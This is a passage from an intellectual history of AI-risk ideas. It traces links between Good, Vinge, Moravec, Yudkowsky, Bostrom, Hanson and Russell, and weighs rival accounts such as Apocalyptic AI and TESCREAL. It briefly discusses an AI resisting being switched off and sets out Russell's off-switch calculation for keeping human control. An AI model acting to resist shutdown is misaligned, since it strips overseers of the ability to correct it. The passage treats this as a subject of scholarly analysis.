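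Vinge is the best-documented link between Yudkowsky and the older writers. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly revised version of his essay, cites Moravec, Good, Minsky's *Society of Mind* and Drexler's nanotechnology book *Engines of Creation*. Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins.

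Moravec kept a copy of this essay on his Carnegie Mellon website, apparently with the background material for *Robot*. The two men therefore knew each other's work, but Vinge thought the posthuman era could be "pretty bad", while Moravec looked forward to it. In September 1998 Vinge answered questions from the Extropians. In *Singularity discussion has begun*, Hanson (1998) opened two weeks of debate on Vinge's ideas and named Yudkowsky as one of the first two people to post.

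Minsky chaired Drexler's doctoral committee and wrote the afterword for Vinge's *True Names*. Yudkowsky quotes from a collection called *True Names and Other Dangers*, but Minsky wrote his afterword for the novel itself, so we can only guess whether Yudkowsky read Minsky's warning along with Vinge's story.

If Moravec had never written anything, Hanson would lack the idea of mind children. Bostrom would lack his lower estimate of the brain's computing power but still have the higher one, which puts fast enough hardware only about a decade later. Yudkowsky's case for catastrophe would lose very little, because it depends on Good's intelligence explosion and the claim that intelligence does not bring good goals, neither of which came from Moravec. The audience would be harder to replace, because few people in the 1990s outside groups like the Extropians would have spent a December arguing about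 the morals of superintelligence.

### Stuart Russell and the purpose in the machine

Someone can reach the same worry without caring about posthumans. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, builds on Wiener's 1960 warning about the purposes people put into machines. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that AI researchers have made a basic mistake by building machines that pursue fixed objectives, because people cannot state their objectives completely. He proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those are, and learn about them from what people do.

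Some invented figures show why the uncertainty helps. Suppose a machine thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of costing the owner 10. It has three options:

1. If it acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
3. If it lets the owner decide, the owner will allow a good plan and switch the machine off to prevent a bad one. The average result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

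The machine therefore has a reason to let the owner control the off switch. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by letting the owner decide. The argument also depends on the owner being able to recognise a bad plan, which Minsky gave reasons to doubt in 1984.

This calculation applies to a household robot and does not involve uploading, space colonies or a duty to create greater minds. Russell also applies his criticism of fixed objectives to the programs that choose what people see on social media, which few people would consider successors to humanity.

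This suggests a separate line, running from Wiener and Turing through Good to Russell, in which the machine's purpose is an engineering problem. Parts of it are well supported. Good worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war. The first edition of Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, published in 1995, had a section on what would happen if AI succeeded, before Bostrom or Yudkowsky had become known for writing on the subject.

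But the two lineages are connected. Vinge and Yudkowsky both built on Good. Russell and Norvig credit Minsky with the Riemann hypothesis machine, and the 2010 edition of their textbook discusses Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. Russell came to the problem by his own route, then read the people who had come to it by the other, and he praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out.

Weizenbaum did not belong to this line either. He worked at MIT alongside Minsky and debated Moravec in public, but contact with them only hardened his opposition. His objection to treating people as information-processing machines applies to Bostrom almost as much as to Moravec. If anyone continues Weizenbaum's line today, it is people who, unlike Bostrom and Yudkowsky, reject both the hope for machine successors and the fear of them.

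### Where the story begins

Historians and critics have traced this lineage in several ways, depending heavily on where they start. Muehlhauser's timeline runs from Butler through Karel Čapek's 1921 play about robots that destroy humanity to Vinge in 1993. It includes only new ideas that bear on AI as a potential catastrophe, so Moravec appears as someone who saw a danger, and his entry does not show that he looked forward to the outcome.

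A timeline also shows only who came first, and Muehlhauser rarely says who had read whom. He told a sceptical reader that the history might reduce hero worship and help people judge how often thinkers reach these conclusions independently. He also stood to gain from a long history, because he ran Yudkowsky's institute at the time and a pedigree going back to 1863 makes a small cause look more respectable. Another reader called the list cherry-picked because it left out sceptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993, and got no names from that period.

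Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, starts with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises his theory of "Apocalyptic AI", in which Moravec is the founder and the inventor Ray Kurzweil the populariser. In both the old texts and the new ones, Geraci finds people who feel trapped in slow minds and dying bodies and believe that a glorious new world is coming, where they will leave their mortal condition behind. He also finds the same two stages in both. In the Book of Revelation, Jesus reigns for a thousand years before the Earth's final destruction. In the newer version, technology creates a paradise on Earth and then overthrows biological life.

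This fits Moravec's long retirement and swift takeover very well, and it helps explain why hope and dread so often appear together. It is weaker evidence that Moravec took the retirement from scripture, even indirectly. He derived it from an argument about robots and wages, so Geraci would need to show more than a resemblance. A resemblance to prophecy is also no evidence about whether a machine with a badly chosen goal would resist being switched off.

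Geraci named the theory and wrote a book about it, and it gives scholars of religion a claim on a fashionable subject. Geraci and Robinson's symposium does include a critical essay by Syed Mustafa Ali, who argues that Geraci has missed the history of race and colonialism.

Bell and Taillandier start with politics in Britain after the First World War. J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, two socialist scientists, hoped that biology would let people direct their own evolution. In 1929 Bernal imagined humans who would spend 60 to 120 years in a "larval" state, occupied with dancing, poetry and lovemaking, and then gradually become machines. On this account, AI became part of an older programme for remaking people, and that programme moved from socialism to liberalism. Max More wanted markets to replace nearly every other institution. Bostrom wanted governments to cooperate against dangerous technologies,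 and in 1998 he and other Extropians founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make room for people who weren't libertarians.

Existential risk then looks like a development within transhumanism. Taillandier's *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* describes transhumanist visions ranging from utopias to warnings of catastrophe that call for preserving intelligence and civilisation over the long term. This explains how Bostrom could want people to become posthuman and still fear AI. It explains less about people who never wanted a posthuman future. Wiener is absent from the part of the history leading to Bostrom, and Russell's book is cited only for the phrase "value alignment problem". Bell and Taillandier, both historians of political thought, complain that political scientists have neglected transhumanism, and a lineage with political origins supports that complaint.

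Fisher and Severini begin by tracing the idea of the Singularity from Adams and von Neumann to Vinge and Kurzweil. They divide people into "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. They deliberately set aside whether the change would be good, so their definition puts Moravec and Yudkowsky in the same group. This grouping is reasonable for their question, but it cannot show whether one man's ideas came from the other's.

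They do show that people who fear AI and people who welcome it both have to convince the public that the change is coming at all. The political scientists Fisher and Severini conclude that the debate needs a wider idea of who counts as an expert. Their own discipline would benefit from that, but that isn't a reason to reject the idea.

### The TESCREAL dispute

The most hostile account traces both Yudkowsky and the people he wants to stop back to eugenics. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Cosmism is close to extropianism, effective altruism uses evidence to try to do as much good as possible, and longtermism gives great weight to the distant future.) In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the race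 to build human-level AI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that eugenic prejudices remain widespread in the movement, and that talk of "safety" helps companies avoid accountability.

Part of the lineage does go back to eugenics. Bell and Taillandier report that Haldane and Bernal both advocated some eugenics, although Haldane thought mainstream eugenicists were using outdated biology to justify inequality. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a prominent eugenicist. The link is much weaker for Moravec, Minsky and Vinge, who reasoned from computers rather than from breeding. A bad origin also does not make a claim false. Epidemiologists still calculate correlations, although Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were eugenicists.

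Torres also slightly oversimplifies the origin of the term "existential risk". In the Sirius interview *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres says the term first meant anything that might prevent a posthuman civilisation. Bostrom's 2002 definition does not mention posthumans, but Torres is right about its spirit, because Bostrom did count it as a disaster if humans never became more than human.

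Gebru and Torres have their own interests in this argument. Torres used to be a transhumanist, and tells Sirius that this was partly because the technology seemed inevitable. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the two coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics in the twenty-first century, so the eugenics framing came before the name. Gebru founded a research institute, and the paper urges researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead of one that can do everything. Groups that prefer this kind of work benefit if "safety" sounds like an excuse.

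The best reply is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* by Ozy Brennan, who is sympathetic to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen have a lot in common, even though Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up. Both believe that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that minds descended from humanity should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem very similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech.

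But people can share premises without belonging to a single movement. Brennan points out that many people worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all.

### Three readings of the same evidence

One possibility is that there was a single lineage, which split over values. This would explain the argument of December 1998, in which two people with the same forecast and the same hope of becoming posthuman disagreed about whether to insist on human survival. It would also explain why Hanson and Bostrom judged the same imagined world, crowded with uploads, so differently. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, an article on transhumanist politics, calls transhumanism "a distinctly schismatic discourse", which implies that its factions had a common origin.

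However, the split was only partly about values, since Yudkowsky changed sides largely because his beliefs about machines changed. This reading also leaves out Wiener and Russell, who never belonged to the group that split.

The theory that there were two lineages with a shared forecast can account for people who worry about a machine's purpose but find the whole idea of mind children absurd. But it fails if the lineages are divided into people who welcomed machine successors and people who feared them. Yudkowsky spent his youth among Moravec's admirers, and Good and Minsky each expressed both attitudes. If there are two lineages, they differ in background, with Russell in one and Yudkowsky in the other, and both men are worried.

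The third possibility is a network with no main line of descent. Muehlhauser leans this way when he writes that the ideas "grew and mutated" as they passed from mind to mind. *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) also points this way, finding three partly conflicting visions among transhumanists since the 1960s. In one, individuals remake themselves without limit; in another, people discover the way forward through markets; in the third, people weigh everyone's interests over the very long term. A network can accommodate both Good, whom nearly everybody cites, and Minsky, who helped both Vinge and Drexler.

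A network accommodates these thinkers a little too easily, since almost any group will form one if a historian collects enough acquaintances. The network is informative only if it shows what passed along each link. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion reached nearly everyone. Moravec's hardware estimates reached Vinge and Bostrom, while his belief that machines are humanity's children persuaded Hanson but not Bostrom. The fear of giving a machine a badly chosen purpose spread by at least two routes, one from Wiener to Russell and the other through arguments on the Extropian mailing list.

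The missing messages from the list's first years could still change this account. If members were already quoting Wiener in 1992, the two routes met much earlier than the surviving record suggests. If they were mostly quoting *Mind Children*, the case for a single lineage that later split would be stronger, at least for Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky.
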